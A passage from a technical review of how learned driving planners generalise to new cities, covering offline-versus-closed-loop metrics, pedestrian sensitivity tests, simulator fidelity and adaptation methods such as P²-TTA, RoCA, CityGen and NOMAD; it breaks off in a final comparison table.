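With TransFuser, the version that also uses lidar, the gains were smaller and less regular, and training on Singapore reversed them. After that training, all 12 variants pretrained on driving images scored higher than the ordinary backbone in Singapore but lower in the three American cities, where they trailed it by 5 to 23 points on average.

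The Boston to Singapore result also may not be truly zero-shot. Although the planner was not trained on Singapore driving, its backbone was probably trained on images of Singapore's streets. The backbone's training images came from nuScenes, which covers both cities, and Naeinian and colleagues do not mention removing the Singapore images.

The method could still be useful, because an operator can film a new city without labelling anything, and pretraining on that footage may be much cheaper than collecting human driving data for the planner. But it would then prepare a model for a known destination, and the result would not be evidence that the model can cope with an unknown one. Pretraining the same backbone on Boston images alone and repeating the Singapore test would show whether the method also works in a city missing from the pretraining data.

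## Does a better test score mean better driving on the road?

Almost all the drops in planners' scores between cities come from tests on recorded scenes, where a planner proposes a path and the test ends within seconds. A planner that scores ten points lower in Pittsburgh might crash more often there, or it might only clip more kerbs. Researchers mostly use simulators to find out how well such scores predict driving, since they can score a model on recordings and then let it drive.

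### How small errors build up

Suppose a slight bias in a driving model turns the front wheels of an ordinary car 0.1 degrees too far to the right. At 36 km/h, the car will be about half a metre off its line after four seconds and two metres off after eight, because the offset grows with the square of the distance driven. If the error alternates between left and right instead, the car stays in its lane, although the average size of the steering error is the same.

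Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested whether a low average error on recorded drives predicts good driving. They trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator, measured their errors on recorded drives, and then had them attempt 25 trips in a town and weather absent from the training data. Among the half with the lowest squared steering error, the correlation between that error and the share of trips completed was only −0.39. Two networks had similar errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them.

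Adding recordings from cameras facing 30 degrees left and right raised the correlation to 0.77. These views resemble what a car sees after it has drifted, so they partly test whether the model can recover. But drift may not be the whole explanation, because Codevilla and colleagues also tried a metric that adds up errors over successive moments, which should catch a steady bias, and it did not improve the correlation.

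### Why a model without sensors can score well

A network that receives only the car's own speed and acceleration can match human paths closely, as the nuScenes results showed. One reason is that the recorded motion already contains the human's reaction. If the driver has begun to brake for a pedestrian, the network only has to continue braking. When the network drives the car itself, no human has started braking, so the car continues towards a pedestrian the network cannot detect.

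Because most driving is uneventful, an average score can hide large errors in the few difficult scenes. In a hypothetical test of 100 scenes, 90 are steady driving and 10 contain a turn or a hazard. A network without sensors is off by 0.3 metres in the easy scenes and 3 metres in the hard ones, for an average of 0.57 metres. A camera-based model that is off by 0.5 metres and 1 metre averages 0.55 metres. The scores are almost equal, but the first network may crash in all 10 hard scenes.

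### Offline scores that predict driving better

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison on longer CARLA routes with more complex traffic. They used the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. Two error measures that had correlated at about 0.65 with completed trips in 2018 correlated at only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. An offline measure that predicts driving in one simple town may therefore predict it poorly on harder roads, although the switch from completed trips to the driving score could account for part of the drop.

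Aich and colleagues propose giving more weight to errors the model makes when it is uncertain. They run the network several times on the same input with random parts switched off, and the more its outputs vary, the more weight they give the error. This measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score.

NAVSIM's second version relies instead on its added stage of synthetic views. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* places these up to two metres to either side of the human driver's path. A view counts more the closer it is to where the planner's first plan ends. One half a metre from that point gets about 29% of the weight of one exactly there, and one a metre away gets less than 1%.

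| Offline measure | Simulated driving measure | Models compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared steering error, forward camera (Codevilla and colleagues) | Trips completed | 45 networks, better half | 0.39 |
| The same, with side cameras | Trips completed | 45 networks, better half | 0.77 |
| Relative steering error above a threshold (Aich and colleagues) | Driving score | 82 | 0.56 |
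| Uncertainty-weighted error | Driving score | 82 | 0.69 |
| NAVSIM-style score, one stage (*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*) | nuPlan closed-loop score | 83 | 0.83 |
| NAVSIM-style score, two stages | nuPlan closed-loop score | 83 | 0.89 |

The rows are not directly comparable. All 82 models in the 2025 study are variants of one planner, some deliberately damaged by switching off 10% to 30% of their units during the test. The 83 planners in the last two rows received the true positions of surrounding objects, so their results don't measure the effect of perception errors. When Aich and colleagues applied NAVSIM's score to their camera-based models in CARLA, the score predicted driving performance less well than it had on nuPlan.

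Unlike the original PDMS, the score in NAVSIM's second version penalises driving against the traffic and running red lights.

### When a developer improves one model

Codevilla and colleagues also tested whether developers can use offline scores to identify which changes to a model make it drive better. They varied six training choices, such as the amount of data, and tested the resulting models in two simulated towns. In each of the 12 cases, they checked whether the setting with the best offline score also produced the best driving. The setting with the lowest squared steering error did so in 6 cases, and the setting with the lowest thresholded relative error did so in 10.

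One of those choices, whether to train on altered images, bears directly on synthetic corruptions. Codevilla and colleagues trained a network with and without such images. The alterations included blur, noise, blacked-out patches, and changes in brightness and contrast. Both versions used heavy dropout, which switches off random units during training.

| | Steering error, familiar town | Steering error, new town | Trips completed, familiar town | Trips completed, new town |
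|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without altered images | 0.0007 | 0.0166 | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| With altered images | 0.0013 | 0.0051 | 22 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

Training on damaged images improved closed-loop driving in a new simulated town, although the network still failed 16 of its 25 trips. The new town also had new weather, so the training may have helped the network handle rain and low sun more than unfamiliar streets. Steering error in the familiar town almost doubled, so a developer who looked only at that error would have rejected the change.

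### Familiar roads with something new on them

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned models in closed loop on 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation. The other keeps the location and traffic but changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal or removing the warning sign from a construction site. The table gives the harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate, which is low if either is low.

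| Model | Standard situations | Changed situations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
| SimLingo | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| HiP-AD | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |
| Orion | 52.5 | 48.5 | 7.7% |
| UniAD | 41.2 | 33.9 | 17.6% |
| TCP | 30.3 | 27.5 | 9.1% |

The average loss is 16.3%, and the success rate fell by 22.8%. The ranking mostly stays the same, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two columns of scores, and the four weakest models keep their order. But a developer choosing the model with the best standard score would pick PlanT 2.0, which falls behind TransFuser++ when the situations change.

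PlanT 2.0 does not use cameras. The simulator gives it the true position of every object. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, its score fell from 100 to 0. Poor perception can't explain this drop. The model had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than a blocked lane.

For the four strongest models, the size of the loss depended heavily on what had changed:

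- Situations that call for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or following pedestrians who are walking in the lane, cost 53.6% on average.
- Unfamiliar obstacles that the car has to steer around cost 33.6%.
- Unfamiliar objects that the car has to brake for cost 7.2%.
- Distractions that call for no reaction, such as a construction site in the next lane, cost least.

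In the most extreme test, a wall blocks the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from around 100 to 0, including that of TransFuser++, whose lidar measures the wall directly. Snow or stickers on a stop sign made no difference to three of the four models.

Image filters add no new obstacles, so a developer could raise a model's score on noisy and blurred images considerably without reducing the failures that lowered scores most here. The situations were solvable. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's true data lost only 1.7%, although Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to handle them.

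Unlike Fail2Drive, which changes the situation but not the place, *Dreaming Across Towns* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2026) changes only the place. Khanzada and Kwon trained an agent in two CARLA towns and tested it in two others, with the same weather and no other traffic. Averaged over five training runs, the agent completed 85.6% of its trips in one new town and 36.6% in the other. An operator who had tested it only in the first new town would have badly overestimated it. Some of the difference may come from the set-up, since the agent received no directions and could not know which way to turn at a junction.

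### Taking the pedestrian out of the picture

An open-loop score also doesn't show why a plan was safe. A planner that detects a pedestrian and yields can get the same score as one that always plans a path too short to reach anyone. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by running each planner on recorded frames, on copies with the pedestrian painted out, and on copies darkened and tinted to resemble night. An independent detector found the pedestrian in all the originals, 8.5% of the painted-out copies and 89.9% of the dark ones.

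From the differences between these plans, they calculated five measures:

- Exposure is the length of the planned path divided by the distance the human drove.
- Hazard sensitivity is how much safer the plan becomes when the pedestrian is visible, on a scale from −1 to 1. It uses only scenes where the plan made without the pedestrian would come within a metre of them.
- Scaling is the rank correlation between that benefit and how hard the car would have to brake.
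- Specificity is 1 if the plan stays the same when a pedestrian who requires no reaction disappears, and falls towards 0 the more the plan moves.
- The lighting ratio is the average change in the plan from removing the pedestrian, divided by the change from darkening the image. A planner that responds to people and ignores the light should score well above 1.

Yang and colleagues applied them to six publicly released planners, three of which (SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5) build on language models.

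| Planner | Exposure | Hazard sensitivity | Specificity | Lighting ratio | Plans that hit the pedestrian at 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 9.9% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 3.1% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 32.1% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 11.2% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 40.5% |

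None of the six planners responded much to the pedestrian. The human drivers' recorded paths score 0.57 on hazard sensitivity, and the best planner scores 0.10. DiffusionDrive rarely hits anyone, largely because it plans to cover only half the distance a human would. Retraining it to keep up with traffic could remove that protection. Planned distance doesn't fully explain the collisions, though, since AutoVLA's plans hit the pedestrian almost three times as often as Alpamayo's, even though Alpamayo's plans are slightly longer.

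In a second set of scenes, from NAVSIM's Singapore recordings, Yang and colleagues found 787 cases in which a planner that could not see the pedestrian would have come within a metre of them. When shown the pedestrian, the planner clearly moved to avoid them in 15 of these cases, or 1.9%. Most of the cases are artificial, because the recorded car was usually standing still and the researchers gave the planner a nonzero speed. At the recorded speeds, the planner clearly moved to avoid the pedestrian in 1 in 53 cases, also 1.9%.

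### What carried over from Boston to Singapore

Yang and colleagues then asked whether a diagnosis made in one city holds in another. They wrote down seven predictions based on 88 Boston frames before looking at any results from 148 Singapore frames. The test covers five planners because they replaced the sixth with a newer release partway through.

Four predictions held. The planners' order by exposure was nearly the same in both cities (rank correlation 0.90). Darkening the image still moved every plan more than removing the pedestrian did, and SimLingo still had the most collisions, whether or not the pedestrian was visible. The order by specificity also carried over, but with a correlation of exactly 0.60, the minimum required to pass. A random ordering of five planners would pass that test, including its requirement that SimLingo come last, about one time in eleven.

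The measured values themselves did not carry over well to Singapore. Only 9 of 15 (60%) stayed within the range estimated in Boston, while Yang and colleagues had predicted more than 70%. They had also predicted that hazard sensitivity would be reliably below 0.15, but for two planners the upper end of the margin of error in Singapore was 0.18 and 0.20. The estimates for those planners were 0.09 and 0.11, so the prediction failed more because there were too few frames than because the planners were responding to pedestrians. The last failed prediction concerned a measure the researchers have since dropped.

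Leaderboard scores were a worse guide. Yang and colleagues ranked all six planners by how often they kept clear of pedestrians in the NAVSIM scenes from Singapore. The rank correlation was 0.09 with NAVSIM's own score and 0.43 with L2 path error on nuScenes. Removing the pedestrian changed a planner's L2 error by at most 0.07 metres, so whether the planner detects a pedestrian hardly affects that metric.

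Specificity in Boston predicted the Singapore ranking best, at 0.83. The rate at which the nuScenes plans hit a pedestrian, which can be measured without edited images, scored 0.81, and six planners are too few to make that difference meaningful. Counting these collisions on scenes with pedestrians nearby may be enough for an operator comparing planners before a move. The edited frames are more useful for finding out why a planner ranks where it does.

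All of these results are open-loop. A planner that does not respond to a pedestrian in one 2.5-second plan might still yield when it replans a moment later, and only closed-loop tests could show that. Whether lighting should leave a plan unchanged is also debatable, since careful drivers slow down in the dark. But in the darkened images, three of the planners planned to drive faster (DiffusionDrive by 37%, SimLingo by 16% and LTF by 12%), and their plans passed closer to the pedestrian. A detection benchmark would not show this, because the pedestrian was usually still detectable.

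### Checking a simulator against real drives

Closed-loop results are only as reliable as the simulator. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which describes a method for moving a CARLA-trained driver into a real vehicle, identifies two gaps between simulation and reality. The observation gap is that real sensors never supply the complete overhead view that the simulator does. The dynamics gap is that a real vehicle responds differently to the same command because of its steering, tyres and delays. At 50 km/h, for example, brakes that respond 0.2 seconds later than the simulated ones add almost three metres to the stopping distance.

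Engineers can look for these gaps by rebuilding a real drive in the simulator and comparing the two:

1. Generate sensor data for the same positions, run the same perception software on the real and the generated data, and compare what it detects.
2. Send the recorded steering and braking commands to the simulated car and compare its path with the real one.
3. Let the software drive in the rebuilt scene and compare the result with what it did on the road. This step also tests how the simulated road users react.

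In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) carried out the first step on a large scale. They recreated frames from 111 nuScenes scenes with a neural renderer, a network that learns a scene from recorded images and can draw it from other positions. They ran three camera-based detectors on the real frames and the recreated ones. They also trained the detectors further, either on images altered with noise, blur and similar changes or on rendered images, to see whether this would bring the two sets of results closer together. The scores are average precision out of 100.

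| Further training | FCOS3D, real | FCOS3D, copy | PETR, real | PETR, copy | BEVFormer, real | BEVFormer, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 32.2 | 13.5 | 38.6 | 20.2 | 38.4 | 29.1 |
| Noise, blur and similar | 32.5 | 13.5 | 34.0 | 20.4 | 38.9 | 31.0 |
| Some rendered images | 31.2 | 23.5 | 35.1 | 29.3 | 38.5 | 31.7 |

Before the extra training, the detectors scored 24% to 58% lower on the simulated copies, although these showed the same streets from the same positions. The simulator also distorted the comparison between detectors. PETR and BEVFormer were practically equal on real frames, but BEVFormer scored 9 points higher on the copies.

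PETR's results show that a detector can improve in the simulator while getting worse on real images. Training on rendered images raised its score on the rendered copies by 9.1 points but lowered its score on real frames by 3.5. That small loss may be acceptable for Lindström and colleagues' purpose, which was to make simulator tests more faithful rather than to improve real detection. But a developer who checked only the simulator score would see a large improvement and miss the loss on real frames.

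Simulated training can also slightly improve results on real images. Lindström and colleagues trained an online mapping model on views rendered as if the car were turned at unusual angles, then tested it in places missing from its training data. Its score rose from 5.2 to 17.3 on simulated views at right angles to the original direction, and from 26.9 to 27.5 on real images.

Those comparisons use positions where a real photograph exists. A closed-loop test needs views from wherever the simulated car goes, and the renderer does worse at positions without a photograph. When the camera was moved two metres sideways, the score of even the most robust detector, BEVFormer, fell from 32.3 to 26.9. There is no real image from that position to compare against, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from poor rendering and how much from the unusual viewpoint.

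### From the simulator to a real vehicle

Aich and colleagues also ran their comparison outside the simulator, using small robotic vehicles, one of them a converted radio-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza. Their uncertainty-weighted measure again did well, but on the longer outdoor routes a plain average of the steering and speed errors correlated better with the driving score. Because they trained separate, simpler networks for these vehicles, the experiment doesn't show how a model's score in simulation relates to that same model's driving on a road. They leave full-size cars to future work.

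A direct test would run the same software on matched routes in simulation and on the road. Suppose a model completes 90% of its routes in simulation and 80% on the road. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 200 runs in each setting. Crashes are much rarer than failed routes, so comparing crash rates would require far more driving.

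### Why a new city needs its own check

The vehicle dynamics check is the most likely of the three replay checks to hold in a new region, provided the operator keeps the same car and the roads have similar surfaces and slopes. The other two depend on what is in the streets. The renderer that Lindström and colleagues used treats every moving object as rigid, which suits cars better than pedestrians, so a simulator that passes in a district full of cars could do worse in one full of people on foot. Lindström and colleagues also had to leave out night scenes and heavy rain because neural renderers could not handle lens flare and water spray, so their results are not evidence that a simulator would work for a rainy city.

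The simulated traffic also leaves out local driving customs. In NAVSIM's second version, the surrounding vehicles in all four cities follow the same rule for keeping behind the car ahead, which does not include Pittsburgh's custom about left turns. Pedestrians repeat their recorded movements without reacting.

Even a difference in following distance can make a test score misleading. Suppose drivers in the first city leave two seconds between cars, which is about 28 metres at 50 km/h. A planner that waits for a 20-metre gap will merge easily there. If drivers in the second city leave only one second, the gaps are about 14 metres, and the same planner may wait at the junction indefinitely. The simulator will not show this problem unless someone sets it up with the second city's gaps.

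*DriveE2E* (2025) combines models of real intersections in the CARLA simulator with traffic recorded by roadside sensors. An operator could use the same method to build a test of a new city's intersections before sending a car there. The operator would still need some real drives through those intersections, with a human ready to take over, to check that the software behaves the same way in simulation as on the road.

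## Which changes resist the usual fixes?

A move to a new city changes many things at once, so Mallak and Maalouf tried to measure the effect of each change separately. They trained small driving networks, mostly on recordings of rural roads on dry summer days with only cars around. They then tested the networks in VISTA, a simulator that redraws real recordings to match the simulated car's position. Each test changed one, two or three of five factors: the surroundings (rural or urban), the season, the weather, the time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals.

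On average, success fell by about 31% from rural to urban roads and by the same amount from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced success by about 10%, and moderate rain lowered it by about 7%. The effects of combined changes were not additive. Moving to urban roads at night reduced success by 29%, slightly less than either change alone, but going from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced it by 81%.

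These averages mix different networks, so the order is less certain than it looks. The spring-to-summer figure must come from a network trained in spring. The detailed results cover only the strongest type of network and include rain only in urban scenes, so a network trained only on rural roads is never tested on rain as the only change. The 7% probably comes from one strong network that had also trained on urban roads.

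### One network in ten environments

Following a single network through the tests is more informative. The network in this table drives using pretrained features, the internal descriptions of images produced by BLIP-2, a large model already trained on internet images. Mallak and Maalouf left BLIP-2 unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it.

| Test environment | Factors changed | Success |
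|---|---|---|
| Rural, summer, dry, day, cars (as in training) | 0 | 100% |
| Autumn | 1 | 96.6% |
| Night | 1 | 92.1% |
| Urban | 1 | 60.6% |
| Winter with snow | 2 | 99.1% |
| Urban, night | 2 | 84.8% |
| Urban, rain | 2 | 80.7% |
| Urban, animals | 2 | 63.6% |
| Urban, night, animals | 3 | 86.0% |
| Urban, rain, animals | 3 | 84.8% |

For this network, darkness and snow are nearly solved, but a change of place resists the usual fixes. Performance fell by 8 points at night and by 39 on urban roads.

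But the same network did much better on urban roads at night or in rain than on dry urban roads by day. Darkness and rain don't make a city easier to drive in, so the test roads must differ in some other way, probably because VISTA builds each environment from different recorded drives. The dry daytime recordings may contain sharper bends, for example. Such differences would also explain some of the combinations that don't add up.

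Mallak and Maalouf report that networks with pretrained features stay above 85% under three changes, while a similar network without them falls to 49%. The benefit is large, but the 85% figure overstates the networks' robustness. For the BLIP-2 network, the three-change average covers only three environments, and none is an urban road on a dry day.

Pretrained features also take time to compute. The network took about 17 milliseconds per decision without them and 2,355 with BLIP-2, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 33 metres. DINO, a smaller pretrained model, took about 40 milliseconds and still averaged 84% across the changed conditions, compared with 57% without pretrained features.

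The driving task was simple. Each run lasted under seven seconds and counted as a success if the car reached the end without an early stop. The scoring didn't cover traffic lights, signs or right of way, so the 31% for urban roads doesn't reflect much of what makes an unfamiliar city difficult.

### Adapting while driving

Test-time adaptation updates a model during use from the unlabelled data it receives. A developer doesn't need to collect anything in the new region first, which makes it the most convenient of the fixes. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* describes a version called P²-TTA. It adjusts only some of the scale and offset values in the model's normalisation layers, which keep internal signals within a standard range. These are about one parameter in 10,000. (The paper gives 0.11%, but its own counts come to about 0.01%.)

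At each new frame, P²-TTA does the following:

1. It measures how unsure the model is about the objects it detects, and how far the car now is from where the model's previous plan would have put it.
2. It changes the adjustable parameters slightly to reduce both numbers, and keeps them close to their recent average.
3. It accepts the change only if the previous plan, recalculated with the new parameters, would have ended closer to the car's actual position. Otherwise it restores the old parameters.

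With both the detection and position measures, the planner UniAD regained 29.5% of the path accuracy it had lost to heavy artificial noise, and its collision rate fell. With the detection measure alone, it regained only 1.4%, presumably because a model can become more confident without becoming more correct. With the position measure alone, it regained 20.2%, but its collision rate rose.

These percentages are recovery rates, the share of the lost performance that adaptation wins back:

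recovery rate = (damaged − adapted) / (damaged − clean)

UniAD's path error was 0.94 metres on clean images, 1.38 with noise, and 1.25 with noise and adaptation. The recovery rate is therefore (1.38 − 1.25) / (1.38 − 0.94), or 29.5%. The next table gives averages for six planners on nuScenes, with each filter at its highest severity.

| Filter | Lost path accuracy recovered | Collision increase recovered |
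|---|---|---|
| Noise | 36.4% | 30.0% |
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% |

An average of recovery rates can mislead, because a planner that lost almost no accuracy counts as much as one that lost a lot. Noise added only 2 centimetres to CoIRL-AD's path error, and that planner's recovery rate was 94.8%, while the other five averaged 25%. Fog has the best average recovery rate in the table, but it had added less than 10 centimetres to most planners' path error.

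On NAVSIM, the seven planners recovered an average of 9.3% of the PDMS they lost under noise, and none gained a full point. LTF's score fell from 88.8 to 75.3, then recovered to 75.5. NAVSIM allowed only one update per scene, whereas on nuScenes the updates built up over a whole scene, so the low recovery may partly reflect the short test.

All of these tests used filters, but the researchers also let the Boston-trained SparseDrive adapt in Singapore.

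| District | Path error before | Path error after | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 10% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 36% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 21% |

Adaptation helped in every district, but it helped least in Holland Village, where the model's performance had dropped most. The collision rate there fell from 0.51% to 0.47%, while in One-North it fell from 0.45% to 0.25%.

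Even these gains may not carry over to a driverless car. A human is driving in the nuScenes recordings, so when P²-TTA compares the old plan with the car's actual position, it learns, one frame late, where a local driver went. A driverless car follows its own planner. If the planner confidently steers into the wrong lane, the plan and the position still agree, so P²-TTA has no error to learn from.

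The method did help in simulated driving. On ten routes with artificial noise, all five models gained about 4 to 9 points in driving score. TransFuser++ rose from 50.0 to 59.3, still below its 73.4 on clean images, and SparseDriveV2 still collided on eight of the ten routes. These results are somewhat favourable because the researchers reported the best configuration wherever they had several. They did not run this kind of driving test in a new city.

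P²-TTA also depends on accurate positioning. In a test that combined motion blur with position errors of about 1 metre and heading errors of about 2 degrees, UniAD recovered 57.5% of its lost path accuracy. When the errors grew to 2 metres and 5 degrees, it recovered 3.9%. Satellite positioning can easily be that far out between tall buildings, so an operator would need a better way to locate the car.

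### Training on drives from the new city

Domain adaptation starts earlier, with data that the developer collects in the new region before launch. *RoCA*, one such method, builds a library of about 7,000 learned scene descriptions, each paired with a recorded path. For a new scene, it combines the paths of the closest matches and estimates how uncertain the result is. It does both with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar known examples.

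During training in the first city, the planner learns to match both these predictions and the paths of human drivers. In the second city, the developer doesn't have human paths and can use the predictions instead. The table gives results for a small version of SparseDrive, tested on recorded drives.

| Further training in the new city | Path error, Boston to Singapore | Collision rate | Path error, Singapore to Boston | Collision rate |
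|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary model | 0.90 m | 0.17% | 1.01 m | 0.24% |
| None, RoCA used in the first city | 0.79 m | 0.15% | 0.89 m | 0.16% |
| RoCA, no human paths | 0.71 m | 0.13% | 0.69 m | 0.12% |
| Ordinary training on human paths | 0.54 m | 0.11% | 0.67 m | 0.12% |
| RoCA with human paths | 0.49 m | 0.10% | 0.51 m | 0.10% |

In zero-shot transfer (the second row), RoCA reduced the path error by about an eighth in both directions. Training without human paths reduced the error more. It achieved about half the improvement of ordinary training on human paths in Singapore, and almost all of it in Boston.

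A small amount of local human driving data still helped. When the researchers supplied human paths for 5% of the Singapore training data, chosen where RoCA was least certain, the path error fell from 0.71 metres with no human paths to 0.67 metres. With 15%, it fell to 0.56 metres. An operator could therefore use the uncertainty estimates to decide which recordings to process first.

Predictions substituted for human paths may not suit a new region, because they come from recorded paths in the library. A right turn is tight in Boston, but in Singapore it crosses the oncoming lanes and is much wider. If the library holds only Boston's right turns, the planner may learn to make tight ones in Singapore. The average path error would hardly show this, because turns are a small part of most drives.

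RoCA's tests on poor images are less informative. The paper describes a significant drop in performance in low light, but the ordinary model's path error was lower on artificially darkened images (0.58 metres) than on normal images in the main test (0.65 metres). Because darkening didn't increase this error, the test can't show how much RoCA would help at night. Motion blur raised the error to 0.73 metres, and adaptation without human paths reduced it to 0.59 metres.

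### Making the old city look like the new one

*CityGen* generates images of the new city for a model to train on. It takes labelled scenes from Singapore, draws the lane lines and the outline of every object as each camera would see them, and has an image generator fill in the rest in the style of Boston. Descriptions of the style come from unlabelled Boston video. The Singapore labels still apply because every lane and vehicle stays where it was.

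The researchers trained models on these images and then on real Singapore data, and tested them in Boston. For comparison, they trained models on real data from both cities.

| Measure in Boston | Singapore data only | With CityGen | Both cities | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (average precision) | 10.2 | 13.1 | 16.5 | 46% |
| Segmentation (mIoU) | 43.5 | 50.8 | 76.0 | 23% |
| Path error | 1.05 m | 0.98 m | 0.87 m | 35% |
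| Collision rate | 0.44% | 0.35% | 0.37% | more than all |

Memorised test scenes may widen the gap in every row. Oddly, a model trained without any real Boston streets collided less than one trained with them, which suggests that differences of this size are partly chance. A simpler image-enhancement method also reached a collision rate of 0.35%.

The evidence is better for detection. When the researchers generated the images with descriptions of Singapore instead of Boston, average precision was 11.2, so almost two of the three points gained came from Boston's appearance. The same swap raised the planner's path error to 1.17 metres, which is worse than with no generated images.

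CityGen changes only how a street looks. The generated scenes have Boston's buildings and light, but the cars still drive on the left, as they did in Singapore. A planner trained on these scenes adapts to Boston's appearance but is still learning Singapore's traffic rules.

### Practising on a map of the new city

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* reverses this approach. Its method, NOMAD, ignores appearance and changes the road layout. The main test moves a planner from Boston to Singapore:

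1. Train the planner to imitate human drivers in Boston.
2. Build a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density, and place cars on it with random destinations.
3. Let copies of the planner control all the cars. Each gets 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
4. Penalise the planner for drifting far from its Boston habits, so that it doesn't find strange ways to earn points.

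Without the last step, the Boston training, a planner that practised on the Singapore map reached almost all its destinations but moved less like a human driver. The same kind of practice on Boston's map produced much smaller gains in Singapore.

The researchers then tested the planners on real maps with starting positions from recorded traffic. A planner failed if it didn't reach its destination within nine seconds.

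| Cause of failure | Boston to Singapore, before | After | Singapore to Boston, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road, with or without a collision | 36.0% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 2.4% |
| Collision only | 1.2% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% | 33.3% | 9.7% |
| All failures | 57.7% | 7.7% | 63.3% | 13.6% |

Practice on a map looks like a very good fix for changes in geometry. It raised success in Singapore from 42% to about 92% and took only 72 hours on one data-centre graphics processor. A planner moved from Singapore to Pittsburgh also improved substantially with the same settings. By comparison, a planner that imitated human drivers in 3,200 Singapore scenes reached only 55%.

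The recorded human paths scored 88% in the same test, but the researchers had first rounded them to the planner's coarse set of movements, so the test does not show that NOMAD drives better than people.

The planner also has no cameras. It gets the positions of nearby vehicles and road edges directly from the simulator, so none of the perception losses caused by a new city or a dirty lens can occur. The reward doesn't account for traffic lights or giving way, although the map does include the direction of traffic.

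In the main tests, copies of the planner also drive the other cars. The copies may settle on a workable convention for who goes first at a junction, but it may differ from the local one. A planner trained this way for Pittsburgh could do well among its copies and still fail to anticipate human drivers who turn left in front of it. The paper lists local driving culture among the things a map does not capture.

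### What an altered image can't teach

Image filters keep the recorded path as the correct answer, but an unfamiliar sign or rule changes that answer.

A developer preparing a planner for a country with an unfamiliar stop sign might paste the sign into thousands of recorded frames. In most of them the human driver doesn't stop, because the real road had no sign, so the planner learns that it can ignore the sign. To teach the rule, the developer would also have to rewrite the recorded paths so that the car stops, and then change how the traffic behind it reacts. The developer is then building a simulator and needs to know the rule in advance.

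Some traffic rules are not visible in the camera image. Most of the United States allows drivers to turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City forbids it unless a sign permits it. Two junctions can therefore look the same but have different rules. Altering the pixels cannot distinguish them, so the planner needs the city as an input.

Written traffic rules are available as text, so a language model can help a vehicle follow them in a new region. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* describes one such system, LLaDA, which reads the local traffic code and corrects plans that break it. According to the paper, this is effective for explicit rules but weak on the road geometry that smooth driving depends on. Customs such as Pittsburgh's left turn are harder still, because no traffic code describes them.

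### The argument from scale

A developer could skip these fixes and train a larger model on data from many more places. If the data already include left-hand traffic, snow and auto-rickshaws, a new city will differ less from them. The data would also cover many local customs, so the model might recognise a similar one in a new city.

LTF's results in Pittsburgh weakly suggested that training in several cities helps more than extra hours in one. Mallak and Maalouf found a similar benefit from variety in a more controlled comparison. When they added rural night drives to the BLIP-2 network's training, its success on urban roads by day rose from 60.6% to 70.1% without any urban recordings, but its success on urban roads in rain fell from 80.7% to 78.7%.

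The most ambitious evidence comes from Wayve, a British developer of driving software, which published an account in 2025 of a tour of 500 cities. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wayve's results show that large models can drive without local training in cities similar enough to their training data, but still need local recordings in cities with distinctly different traffic. This supports the argument for places that resemble earlier ones, which may well be most places. However, Wayve was reporting on its own product, and the tour was not a controlled test.

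Using a larger planner looks less promising on its own. In the pedestrian tests by Yang and colleagues, the three planners built on language models responded to a visible pedestrian no better than the smaller planners did.

More data also can't settle what to do when two junctions look alike but have different rules. If the training set includes both New York and Boston, the data will show cars turning on red in one city and waiting in the other, and without its location the model can only learn a compromise. A developer can easily supply the location, but the model then needs examples or a written rule from that place. More data should help most with what a new region shares with earlier ones, and least with its unique rules and customs.

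### Where the fixes meet real conditions

In the table below, "real" means a test on recordings from the changed conditions, and "synthetic" means a test using only filters or a simulator. The first two columns draw on several studies, and the others on the paper that introduced each method. NOMAD's city test combines real maps with simulated traffic. Several fixes have been tested on a real change of city, but those tests give a single score for all the differences between the two cities. The last two rows therefore count only tests that measure signs, rules or local behaviour separately.

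| Change | Altered training images | Pretrained features | P²-TTA | RoCA | CityGen | NOMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, snow or fog | Real | Synthetic | Synthetic | Untested | Untested | Untested |
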